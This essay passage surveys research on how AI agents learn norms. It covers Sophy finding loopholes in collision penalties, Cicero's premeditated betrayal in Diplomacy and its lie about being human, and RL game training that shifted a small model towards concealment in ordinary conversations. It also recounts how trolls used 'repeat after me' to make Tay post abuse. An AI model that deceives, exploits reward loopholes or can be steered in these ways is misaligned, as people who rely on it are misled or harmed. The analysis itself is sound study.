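Racing drivers want to beat each other but still owe each other some consideration. Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent for the racing game *Gran Turismo*, won a head-to-head competition against four of the world's best players, as Wurman, Barrett and colleagues reported in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Wurman told Scientific American that the rules of most games protect players from one another, whereas racing cars run so close together that an agent has to learn a refined etiquette. Human referees enforce this etiquette with penalties, which were a key reason Sophy lost its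 first round of races despite being faster than any of the human drivers.

Sophy earned reward for travelling along the track and for gaining ground on opponents, according to *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, a summary of the work. These rewards alone would make a well-aimed bump worthwhile. If Sophy loses 2 metres by bumping a rival who loses 10, it gains 8 metres on that rival.

The designers therefore needed to penalise bad driving but had no precise definition of it. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* explains that Sophy could detect contact with another car but not who was to blame. The designers considered training a classifier to assign blame, but they didn't have enough labelled collisions. Instead they wrote penalties by hand, based on the few examples they had and on conversations with stewards. They tried several rules for assigning fault,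 but the agent found loopholes in all of them that let it collide with opponents.

The reward in *Fast and Daring Wins the Race* penalises every collision with an opponent and adds a further penalty for situations in which a driver is typically at fault. This is cruder than the stewards' norm, because it also penalises a driver who is hit from behind and has done nothing wrong. But since all contact is penalised, an agent can't avoid the penalty by making a collision look like the other driver's fault. The agent may instead become too timid to overtake, much as conventional agents in NormGym stood still to avoid fines. Sony AI reports that Sophy's behaviour improved a lot in a single week, and concludes that the line between fair racing and winning at all costs is thin.

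Sophy got the stewards' judgement only through its designers, who had to learn the norm first, as Cobot's designers had in LambdaMOO. Sophy learned from racing only how to go fast under the penalties they had set.

### Cicero and the value of a promise

In Diplomacy without messages, the most successful agents planned ahead while staying close to human play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent that also negotiates in English. Cicero learned from 125,261 online games between people, 40,408 of which included messages. Those games contained almost 13 million messages in total.

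Cicero has a planner, which chooses moves, and a language model, which writes messages. The developers connected the two with "intents", sets of moves that Cicero plans for itself and for the player it is writing to. To train the language model, they had to label each human message with the moves it implied. The moves players then made were a poor guide, because some players had lied. The developers instead labeled the messages using a model that predicts moves from conversation, trained only on cases where the players seemed to be telling the truth.

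During a game, the planner gives the language model the moves that Cicero really intends to make that turn. Several filters then check each message before Cicero sends it:

- One set of filters looks for nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a small test.
- Another removes messages that don't fit the intended moves. It caught 65% of these in a test, and discarded 24% of all messages.
- A third removes messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects if it carried out its plan, such as telling a player where it is about to attack.

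Experts judged about 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan before filtering. If the test figures also held in real games, the second filter would let through about 2.5 of the 7 inconsistent messages in every 100. Cicero would send 76 of those 100 messages, so about 3% of what it sent would contradict its plan, or roughly four messages in a typical game. The third filter was not meant to promote honesty. Noam Brown, one of the developers, acknowledged in Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the agent sometimes withholds information for strategic reasons and that the team filtered out only the most extreme deception.

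Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Its developers wrote that they kept its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the published transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England defend the North Sea, and once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before making its promise to England. In the same game, Cicero also agreed to a demilitarised zone with England, then soon proposed to Germany that they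 attack England.

Meta's team had already said on Reddit, posting as MetaAI_Official, that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed because it could change its planned moves, but that it didn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. This is more plausible than it sounds because Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so each message could have matched its plan at the time even though the series misled England. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the dispute, accepts that this is technically possible but argues that it is an absurd way to think about deception. An intention that lasts only until the next message is hardly an intention, and England was misled either way.

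The two sides are partly using different definitions. Park and colleagues say a system deceives if it systematically creates false beliefs to serve some goal other than the truth, whether or not it intends anything. They have a good case under that definition. Meta's denial is about intention, which we can't determine from transcripts.

Cicero's formula for choosing its own moves shows more clearly what a promise was worth to it. Cicero maximised

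expected value of the move + 0.003 × ln(probability that a person would make the move after this conversation)

Suppose that after Cicero's promise, a person in its position would keep it 90% of the time and make one particular treacherous move 1% of the time. The second term then gives keeping the promise an advantage of 0.003 × ln(90), or about 0.014. If the value is a share of the game's points, Cicero would betray its ally whenever this raised its expected share by more than about 1.4 percentage points. Its developers acknowledge that it didn't consider how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Players couldn't see one another's usernames during a game, so a betrayed opponent couldn't easily recognise Cicero the next time.

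Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero could mislead people, but not how often it did. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen new games between Cicero and people. They looked for broken commitments by comparing players' stated plans with the orders they submitted, and asked the human players to mark lies. Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the people.

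Cicero's success evidently had little to do with its messages. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, exchanging meaningful messages rather than random old ones added at most about 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres. So a high score in Diplomacy, a game famous for negotiation, isn't good evidence that an agent has learned to negotiate.

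People also lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as an AI, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). This is a problem for any system meant to learn norms from how people treat it, because people may treat a machine differently from how they treat each other.

### Does a bluff stay in the game?

Park and colleagues also describe Pluribus and AlphaStar as deceptive. Pluribus, a poker program, bluffed, and AlphaStar sent troops in one direction in *StarCraft II* while planning to attack elsewhere. These acts deceive but break no norm, because the players have chosen a game whose rules allow bluffing, they all know that the others may bluff, and the harm is usually limited to losing. By contrast, a customer who asks a shop assistant whether a suitcase has any known faults hasn't agreed to be bluffed and relies on the answer.

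Even within a game, permission to lie has limits. Diplomacy players accept lies about fleets, but they probably haven't accepted lies about whether their opponent is human. The website had told users that the site took part in AI research, but not which games included an agent. When a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The filter for broken plans couldn't catch this lie because it wasn't about a move.

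According to a quote in FinTech Weekly, Meta responded to worries about Cicero by saying that the models could only play Diplomacy. That reassurance doesn't apply to a general-purpose language model, which may play a werewolf in a training game and later advise customers with the same weights.

Rewarding Qwen3-4B for winning changed how it deceived others when it played on the hidden side. After reinforcement learning, hidden players accused people they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches, up from 22%, while statements of facts they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the model had moved towards deception that can't be disproved from the record of the game. Its better results on this side didn't carry over to the unfamiliar opponent, so it may have learned mainly how to fool Gemma-3-27B.

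The researchers then tested the model on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations outside the games in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. Another language model played the human in all 290 conversations.

| Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
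| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

After learning to win the games through reinforcement learning, the model told fewer outright falsehoods in ordinary conversation, but it didn't give truthful answers more often. It concealed and equivocated instead, so counting only falsehoods would make it look more honest. This resembles its shift in the games from false statements to accusations that nobody could disprove. The result is fairly direct evidence that a style of deception can carry over from games to ordinary conversation, though it comes from one small model. That model also wasn't compared with one trained for just as long on games without deception, so reinforcement learning in general might have had the same effect.

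*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) examines whether models distinguish permitted deception from forbidden deception, without training them to win. Language-model agents in a game about sustainability announced what they would do next. When they had permission to lie, 65% of the announcements were false, compared with 44% when they didn't. The agents responded to the rule but fell far short of following it. The measure compares announcements with later actions, so it also counts honest changes of plan as false, the same ambiguity as in Cicero's case. Outright betrayal was rare, at no more than about 2% of announcements.

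Models can also carry lessons out of a game as written notes. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 kept a file of lessons from its own games, including sophisticated strategies for deceiving others. The paper warns that the same procedure could produce deceptive prompts for use elsewhere. People can at least read and delete such a file, whereas a habit stored in a model's weights is much harder to inspect or remove.

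To find out whether a model that learns to deceive in a game also deceives outside it, researchers would have to test it before and after the game training, in matched situations that differ only in whether deception is allowed. *Four Bridges* (2026) offers one useful setting, because it gives an agent private information without assigning it a deceptive role. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) offers another, because it has a law against lying that nobody enforces, so an agent that is honest only to avoid punishment would lie there.

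Suppose a model bluffs in 30% of games before training and 80% afterwards. That is no cause for concern if it misleads people who rely on it in 5% of conversations both before and after. If that rate rises from 5% to 25%, the training has made the model more deceptive outside games, even though it still deceives far more often in them. The tests should count evasions as well as falsehoods, and include cases where telling the truth would put the model at a disadvantage and a lie would be hard to detect. They should also include sincere questions that are asked during a game but aren't part of it, such as a Diplomacy player asking whether she is talking to a person.

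## Does interaction teach norms better than curated data?

A developer who wants a model to be polite or honest can write examples of good conduct, pay people to label more of them, and train the model on this curated data. Having it interact with people in a game is worth the cost and risks only if the model learns something about norms that it couldn't learn from curated data, or learns the same things more cheaply.

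Any comparison has to allow for what language models already know from their reading.

### What models know from text

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked four language models to estimate the average rating for every scenario. The table compares the models' errors with the distance between each person's ratings and the average.

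| Model | Average error in points | People it beat | People it beat when rounding to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is fairer, since people could only give whole numbers. But it still favors the models, because they estimated the average while people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of a group rates eating on a bus 3 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 5, so everyone misses it by 2 points, even if they all know how divided the group is. A model that answers 5.5 misses by only half a point. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that such ratings mostly reflect a shared standard rather than personal taste. They suggest giving people the same task as the models, which would settle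 the question.

The models tended to make the same mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 guessed 2.7, and two of the other models also guessed too low. Strimling and colleagues think people had hymns and prayers in mind. All four models rated mumbling at the movies too low, though it is probably the most considerate way to talk there. Somebody who had spent time in churches and cinemas would be less likely to make these mistakes. These mistakes were exceptions, though, since the models' estimates accounted for 82% to 91% of the variation in the average ratings.

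Strimling and colleagues credit this performance to learning from text alone. That is a slight overstatement, because developers also train commercial models on sample answers and people's ratings of answers, though these are curated data too. The models reached this level without taking part in a community, but much of their training text was written by people arguing with one another, so they still learned indirectly from a lot of interaction.

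A norm also involves people's reactions to violations, and the models did worse on these. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri, 2026) presents NormReact, a dataset of 450 short descriptions of norm violations. One describes a man who wears his brother's underwear. For these violations, 871 people judged how the violator's friends and family, acquaintances and strangers would react, and how they should. The possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the violator and staying away. Six language models answered the same questions.

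People expected strangers to do nothing in 60% of cases, acquaintances in 38%, and friends and family in 22%. They expected confrontation from friends and family in 35% of cases, but from strangers in only 8%. The models predicted far more gossip and confrontation than people did, although four of the six shifted towards inaction for strangers. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers should do, the models switched from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

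The models made different kinds of errors. Llama 4 Scout predicted 96% of the reactions that people expected from strangers, but 31% of its predictions were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted fewer of the expected reactions (73%) but had fewer false alarms (20%). Developers have since released newer models, so the size of the bias may have changed.

NormReact compares the models with people's expectations, which may also be wrong. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how much others enforce norms. If the survey respondents did too, the models are further from real behaviour than from the survey answers.

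The cause of the bias is unknown. Rai and colleagues suggest that online text may contain more outrage than restraint, or that later training may reward firm moral answers. The first explanation is plausible because people who let a rude remark pass seldom write about it. A system that watched a real group would at least observe these moments, but it would still have to interpret the silence, which the Instagram agent never learned to do.

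A model that overestimates how much a group punishes may only be too cautious in its own conduct. The error matters more if the model moderates a forum or advises people, because it could punish behaviour the group would tolerate, or persuade users that their neighbours are stricter than they are. Rai and colleagues warn that this might sustain norms that most people privately reject, through the kind of misunderstanding Bicchieri described.

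### Players against paid writers

The closest thing to a direct comparison of interaction and curated data comes from LIGHT, a text-based fantasy world similar to LambdaMOO. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019) introduced LIGHT along with a set of conversations between paid crowdworkers, who played the kinds of characters you might meet in a medieval village. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues turned LIGHT into a free online game. A person and a model each play a character and speak six times. An automatic judge gives the person stars for staying in character, and the person can then start another conversation or leave. More than 13,000 people played.

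The models in the game chose their replies from a list that the researchers had checked for offensive language. Training made a model more likely to choose whatever the human had said next in a recorded conversation. The first models learned only from the crowdworkers. Shuster and colleagues then retrained them twice, adding about 51,000 examples from players the first time and another 180,000 the second.

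The researchers trained models on equal amounts of players' and crowdworkers' conversations, then tested how often each model could pick a player's real reply out of 20 candidates. The model trained on players' conversations succeeded 83.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the one trained on crowdworkers' conversations. The players' conversations also cost about a fifth as much per line, because the only expense was advertising the game. Training on all of them gave an accuracy of 86.0%, while spending the same amount on crowdworkers' conversations would have bought only enough data to reach about 77.5%.

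But the test used dialogue from players, which favours a model trained on such dialogue. Other figures from Shuster and colleagues suggest that a model trained on either source is better at predicting speakers from that source.

| Training data | Picks players' real replies | Picks crowdworkers' real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' conversations | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| Players' conversations | 86.1% | 82.3% |

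The two rows come from separate experiments with slightly different test sets, and the players' data was about twice as large, so the table allows only a rough comparison. It supports using players' conversations to train a model that will talk to players, but doesn't show that such conversations are better training data in general.

Players used the word "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers, "hug" 3.7 times as often and "goodbye" 4 times as often, and they talked much less about farms and harvests. Saying goodbye before leaving is good manners and stabbing reflects a taste for adventure, but the model learned both in the same way. The setting also affects what is acceptable. Shuster and colleagues observe that a thief in the game who threatens to steal your money is far less offensive than a digital assistant that does so.

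Shuster and colleagues also measured how often people went on to another conversation. Adding players' data raised this rate by 1.3 percentage points (± 0.7). Two technical changes, one meant to reduce repetition and the other to make replies less generic, raised it by about 2.5 points each. Using a larger model lowered it by 3.2 points, apparently because the larger model was more boring, though it made fewer mistakes. The rate is a reasonable measure of whether people enjoy the game, but a poor measure of whether the model behaves acceptably, since people can enjoy talking to a rude character.

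LIGHT's training method has a deeper limitation for learning norms, which is that the model had no way to learn from players' disapproval as a sanction, even though that disapproval was in the data. Suppose the model insults a player, who answers, "How dare you!" The model learns that people say this when insulted. It doesn't learn to avoid the insult, because training teaches it to imitate the human's lines and never marks its own lines as mistakes.

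### Judging the agent's own behaviour

DeepMind's experiments in the Playhouse, a simulated three-dimensional home, used people's judgments of what the agent had done. One player sets tasks or asks questions, and the other moves around, handles objects and answers. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate recordings of people playing in pairs. People then gave this agent tasks, and raters watched recordings and marked when the player got closer to the goal or made a mistake. They made 5.1 million marks, including some on recordings of people.

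The researchers turned the marks into a reward as follows:

1. A program assigns each moment of a recording a number, U, which stands for how well the task is going.
2. Training adjusts the program so that U rises between two moments if the raters marked progress there, and falls if they marked a mistake. The bigger the rise, the surer the program is that the later moment is better. A rise of 2 corresponds to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or 88%.
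3. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in U.

For example, if the agent picks up the tissue roll it was asked for, U might rise from 1 to 3, which earns it 2 points. If it then drops the roll, U returns to 1 and it loses those 2 points, so it can't accumulate points by picking up the same roll over and over.

When people tested the resulting agent live, it succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human success rate and significantly better than the agent that only imitated. It succeeded about twice as often as that agent at putting one object next to another. Even an imitation agent with more than twice as many weights did worse. Abramson and colleagues also repeated the whole cycle twice for tower building. Each round of new play and new marks improved the agent, and after the second it scored higher than people.

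The marks probably helped because they addressed mistakes the agent was actually making, whereas recordings of competent people contain few mistakes to learn from. But the researchers used the marks in addition to the recordings and didn't test whether they could replace them. Spending the same effort on recording more human play might have produced some of the improvement.

It's also debatable whether this counts as learning by interaction. The raters were outsiders watching recordings, so their marks are labelled data. While learning from the reward, the agent practised with replays of people's instructions, so nobody could answer its questions or object to what it did. The experiment shows that curated data works better when some of it is about the learner's own behaviour.

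The raters judged an agent's progress towards whatever the other player had asked for. An agent told to take a housemate's dinner would get good marks for taking it. The experiment measured obedience and competence, but following a norm may require an agent to refuse a request.

### Learning from ordinary conversations

People who use chatbots often say what is wrong with an answer without being asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, examined WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between the public and ChatGPT. Users tried again and gave some feedback, such as asking for more detail, in about 27% of their messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%.

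The researchers used the collection to train Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint, and the researchers trained Llama to favour the rewrite over the original. In the second, Llama wrote 64 answers to a request, and a scoring program picked the best and the worst using a summary of that user's tastes. The researchers then trained Llama to favour the best over the worst. They also ran each method without the user information, leaving out the complaint in the first and the summary in the second.

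A language model compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The table shows how often it chose the trained model's answer.

| Training | Preferred overall | Better suited to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| Rewrites without the user's complaint | 46.3% | 52.5% |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 54.6% |
| Scores without the summary of tastes | 47.9% | 52.7% |
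| Scores with the summary | 51.3% | 61.0% |

Rewriting raised the overall figure by 19.5 percentage points, 13.8 without the user's complaint and another 5.7 with it. With the scoring method, knowing the user's tastes accounted for 3.4 of the 18.8 points gained. So users taught the model something, but most of the improvement would have happened without their feedback. Jin and colleagues also had to filter the conversations, and without the filter the method that used complaints gained very little.

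To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. Llama was therefore correcting its own answers in response to complaints about ChatGPT's. Complaints about Llama's own answers might have taught it more, as the raters' marks did in the Playhouse.

None of the models in the comparison learned from paid annotators' ratings of answers, the usual curated alternative, so the study can't show whether users' complaints are better or worse than those ratings. It also didn't measure compliance with norms, although Jin and colleagues include social norms among the things future models should learn from interaction. Their judge assessed whether an answer suited the user and followed the request, and an answer can do both and still break a norm, as when a wedding speech offends the guests.

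Personalisation may work against learning norms. In the summaries, 84.5% of a sample of users preferred a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. A model that adapts to each user learns many individual tastes, as Cobot did. To learn a norm, such as how to give a wedding speech, it would have to learn what the guests expect of any speaker, regardless of which user asks for the speech.

### The case for interaction

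Gillian Hadfield is a leading advocate of building machines that learn norms from the groups around them. In her talk *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025), she criticises the idea of extracting human values and embedding them in a machine, and argues that static documents such as constitutions are not enough because a society's shared judgments change and the machine has to keep up. In the abstract of an earlier ICML version of the talk, which has the same title, she adds that societies work without giving everyone the same preferences, because people who want different things can get along by fitting their behaviour to a shared classification of what is acceptable.

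An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls for AI systems that can decide in the moment what a particular setting requires, rather than relying solely on values acquired in training. Such systems can still use those values, and the case for learning through interaction doesn't require a machine to enter a community knowing nothing. The Instagram agent's case suggests that people wouldn't tolerate such a machine for long.

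In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), including Hadfield, give several reasons why training data can't be enough. Norms are extremely numerous, differ between groups and can change within a single episode of repeated interaction. Many are also arbitrary, so a newcomer can't derive them from general principles of decency. Citing Leibo and colleagues among others, Wynn and colleagues argue that these arbitrary rules help keep a group's other norms stable, so a machine can't safely ignore them as trivial.

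Strimling and colleagues' results count against the idea that models can't learn norms from text because norms are unwritten. No official body publishes rules for laughing on a bus, but people have evidently written enough about such things for a model to estimate the average opinion well. The argument from local variation is much stronger. A model can't learn from general text that customers at one particular bakery ask who came last, and Strimling and colleagues tested only opinions common across the United States. The argument from change is plausible but mostly untested here, since their ratings all come from January 2023 and can't show how quickly a model's knowledge goes out of date.

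Even if interaction is necessary, models may not be able to learn from it. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, a newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two other language models that follow a hidden rule about how to write, such as using more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others answer only "No response", a vague sanction of the kind people often use. If it follows the rule, they share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly and so gives it a practical reason to fit in.

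Newcomers given only a memory of the last ten discussions largely failed to follow the rules, even when they used a much stronger model. They did better with an added component that looks for a norm in the record and edits their answers to fit it. But the results depended heavily on which model ran the component and on the type of rule.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents habits that were not part of the rule, such as using a triangle symbol or the made-up word "velmish". The better a newcomer followed the rule, the more it also copied these habits. Many newcomers copied the habits more often than they obeyed the rule, and the problem persisted even when the researchers penalised the copying. Components that compared accepted answers with rejected ones copied somewhat less, which suggests that attention to sanctions helps.

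GPT-5.6 Sol avoided this mistake in NormGym, but a red X marked every violation there. The only feedback Wynn and colleagues' newcomers got was silence, and some of the components saw only examples of correct answers. If everyone who follows the rule also writes "velmish", a learner can't tell from those examples which of the two matters. So interaction helps most if the group's reactions distinguish the norm from everything else its members happen to do, and if the learner pays attention to the difference.

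These communities, like NormGym's, consist of programs. People might be more forgiving of a newcomer, or explain what it did wrong, but they might also leave before it had worked anything out.

### The case for curation

The main argument for curated data is that developers can check it before the system learns from it. They can read the examples, add missing cases, and explain why each lesson belongs there. A written constitution, a list of principles that a model is trained to follow, is especially easy to check because critics can quote a sentence and dispute it. By contrast, players' habits led LIGHT's models to talk more about stabbing without anyone at Facebook deciding that they should.

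*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) similarly contrasts norms that designers impose on artificial agents with norms that emerge among the agents. Emergent norms adapt better when designers can't foresee every situation. But without oversight, a group may get stuck with the results of an early accident or shut out those who don't conform. The blue-berry norm that some of Vinitsky and colleagues' agents settled on is an example of the first danger.

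The ability to inspect data is less reassuring when the dataset is large. Nobody can read 5.1 million marks, so in practice a developer checks samples and the instructions given to raters. Reading the data also doesn't reveal everything a model will learn or fail to learn from it. The scenarios in NormReact come from Social Chemistry, whose rules of thumb are typically judgments that something is rude or wrong. A model could learn every rule without learning that strangers usually don't challenge people who break them.

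Once someone has noticed a gap like this, however, curated data can fill it directly. Rai and colleagues asked people to predict who would react and how, and a developer could train a model on such answers. A system that relied on live interaction would have to encounter many violations and correctly interpret the times when nobody reacted. Survey answers show only what people expect, though, so it would be sensible to check them against observations of real groups.

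Curators can also balance a dataset, but only across the people they recruit and the questions they think to ask. Rai and colleagues sampled about 90 situations for each of five areas of morality, a balance that live conversation would be unlikely to produce. Yet all the judgments concern American society. LIGHT's crowdworkers talked about crops and taxes more than players wanted, probably because they were doing a job. People paid to imagine an interaction may not behave as they would in a real one.

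Finally, a developer may have good reasons for a curated rule, but those reasons don't make it the group's norm. A constitution that requires a model to be considerate doesn't settle whether that means standing in line in this bakery or sitting down and asking who came last. Hadfield's criticism of static documents is right about such cases but has less force for moral principles. A model shouldn't have to learn from each new group whether it may deceive customers, and a group in which everyone deceives them shouldn't be able to teach it that this is fine.

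The best approach is therefore probably to teach the principles that should hold everywhere through curated data, and to let the system learn local norms from the people it meets or simply tell it what they are. Telling a system the norms is underrated, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results in NormGym showed. LIGHT also did best with both kinds of data, reaching 87.2% compared with 86.0% for players' conversations alone, but the combined data contained more examples, which may explain the improvement.

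### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained one copy of a model on interaction data and another on an equal amount of curated data about the same norms, then tested whether each copy followed those norms. LIGHT matched the amounts of data but tested how well models predicted dialogue. The Playhouse agents had the same basic design, but one received extra data. Jin and colleagues used one model throughout and isolated the user's contribution, but did not compare it with curated data.

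To compare interaction with curated data, researchers could study several real online groups that have different norms and whose members agree to take part. One copy of a model would join the groups and learn from members' reactions to what it and others did. Another copy would learn from examples that members of the same groups wrote and labelled. A third would see the same conversations as the first, but with the reactions removed, to show whether the reactions teach the model anything it couldn't learn by imitation.

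Researchers comparing interaction with curated data would have to decide what to match. In LIGHT, players' data led by about 3 percentage points when the researchers matched the number of examples, and by about 8.5 when they matched the cost. Matching members' time would also be reasonable, because a norm that someone can write down in a minute may take hours of awkward encounters to discover. Members may be unable to put other norms into words, though.

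The test material should come from neither source, because a model trained on conversations has an advantage in predicting more of them. Instead, members who hadn't helped with the training could judge how each copy behaves in new situations, including some where obeying the norm puts the model at a disadvantage. The researchers should also put every copy into a group that none of the copies has met. If the copy that learned from reactions did better only in its old groups, it would have learned only those groups' norms. If it also adapted to the new group faster, it would have learned something about how to find norms, which a list of rules is much less likely to teach.

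## How do systems pick up abuse from the people they talk to?

Cobot's most enthusiastic trainers wanted it to be livelier, and strangers who disliked the Instagram agent's questions could ignore them. Other systems have dealt with people who deliberately tested what they could make a machine say. Several chatbots have insulted people, threatened them or praised Hitler. Some learned this from their users, which is how commentators usually explain such cases, but others may have learned nothing, and one picked up its remarks from people who had never spoken to it.

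### Four routes

Suppose a troll, meaning somebody who provokes people for fun, wants a chatbot to call a woman named Anna a thief. He could manage it in any of these ways:

- **Repeating on request.** He asks the chatbot to repeat "Anna is a thief", and it does.
- **Taught replies.** The chatbot lets users teach it answers. He enters "Anna is a thief" as the answer to "Who is Anna?", and the program stores it.
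- **Training on logged conversations.** The developer saves what users type and later trains on it. If the accusation appears often enough, the next version becomes more likely to produce it.
- **Steering one conversation.** He fills a chat with stories about Anna stealing and then asks the chatbot what it thinks of her. A language model tends to continue in the spirit of its context, so it may well agree.

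| Route | What the system keeps | Who else gets the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating on request | Nothing | Anyone who sees the reply |
| Taught replies | The sentence, word for word | Anyone who asks the same question |
| Training on logged conversations | Changed weights | Possibly any later user |
| Steering one conversation | Nothing once the context is gone | Anyone else in that conversation |

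A screenshot of the chatbot calling Anna a thief would look the same in all four cases. But if a repeat command caused the output, the model wouldn't be at fault, and the developer wouldn't need to retrain it.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and two messaging services. Tay imitated the chatter of a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, including Holocaust denial and a call for genocide.

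The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which drew on a search of Tay's tweets, traced many of the worst to users who had typed "repeat after me" followed by whatever they wanted Tay to post. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) adds that Tay would apparently repeat almost anything. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft's programmers built this command in or Tay somehow picked it up, but in either case, copying a sentence on request doesn't mean the chatbot has adopted the opinion in it.

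Other offensive tweets were not copies. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The tweet doesn't show where its words came from, though people often cite it as proof that Tay had absorbed its users' views. *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, published by New America, says Microsoft had built Tay's language abilities on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. A program that combines phrases from such sources could produce the Gervais tweet without trolls' help. The same is true of "It was made up", Tay's answer when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened. That is a common reply to questions about whether something happened, and a program with no information about the Holocaust might use it there by mistake.

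Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge found that within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and tweeted "i love feminism now". If a united crowd had gradually retrained Tay, its answers should have drifted in one direction. The mixture looks more like the output of a program that picked replies from many sources, possibly including that day's users.

Tay's tweets are a poor record of what the program had learned, because Microsoft may have written some of them. Users tried hard to make Tay support Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world, and it told one of them "i think i do". It later answered questions about Gamergate with nearly identical statements that all genders are equal. The Washington Post inferred that the team behind Tay, which included editorial staff, had begun to step in. That seems likely, though the replies could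 also have been canned answers, prepared earlier and triggered only by certain wordings.

Microsoft's own account doesn't establish whether Tay learned abuse gradually or was made to produce it with the repeat command. A spokesperson first blamed a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported. The company then described a coordinated attack that had "exploited a vulnerability", and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised for a "critical oversight" without saying what Microsoft had overlooked. These phrases fit the repeat command at least as well as gradual learning. Lee did write that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", but he was describing AI systems in general.

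The evidence that Tay learned from its users comes mostly from descriptions of its design. Walker (2016) quotes a developer who told BuzzFeed on launch day that Tay got smarter the more you talked to her, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft takes bot 'Tay' offline after offensive remarks* (2016) described a program that parroted comments and then generated answers from all its interactions. If these descriptions are right, Tay stored replies, trained very quickly on conversations, or did both. But Microsoft never published the design or the conversation logs, so outsiders can't check whether Tay was learning this way during its 16 hours online, or how much the learning contributed.

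Comparing Tay's early and late replies in its logs could show whether it learned abuse from its users. Suppose 100 new users asked Tay an innocent question in the first hour and another 100 asked the same question in the last. If one of the early users and twenty of the later ones got an offensive answer, Tay had probably learned from the people in between. If the numbers were about equal, the trolls had mostly found weaknesses that were there from the start. The Verge and The Washington Post didn't attempt a count like this and relied on striking examples, which is reasonable for news reports written within days.

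Tay's repetition of users' abuse is well documented. It is plausible that Tay also learned from users, but this is unproven. Nobody can tell from single tweets how far users steered Tay within a conversation. Microsoft had hoped to reproduce the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. The different outcomes suggest that the users matter a great deal, but the two chatbots also differed in language and legal setting.

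### Steering without learning

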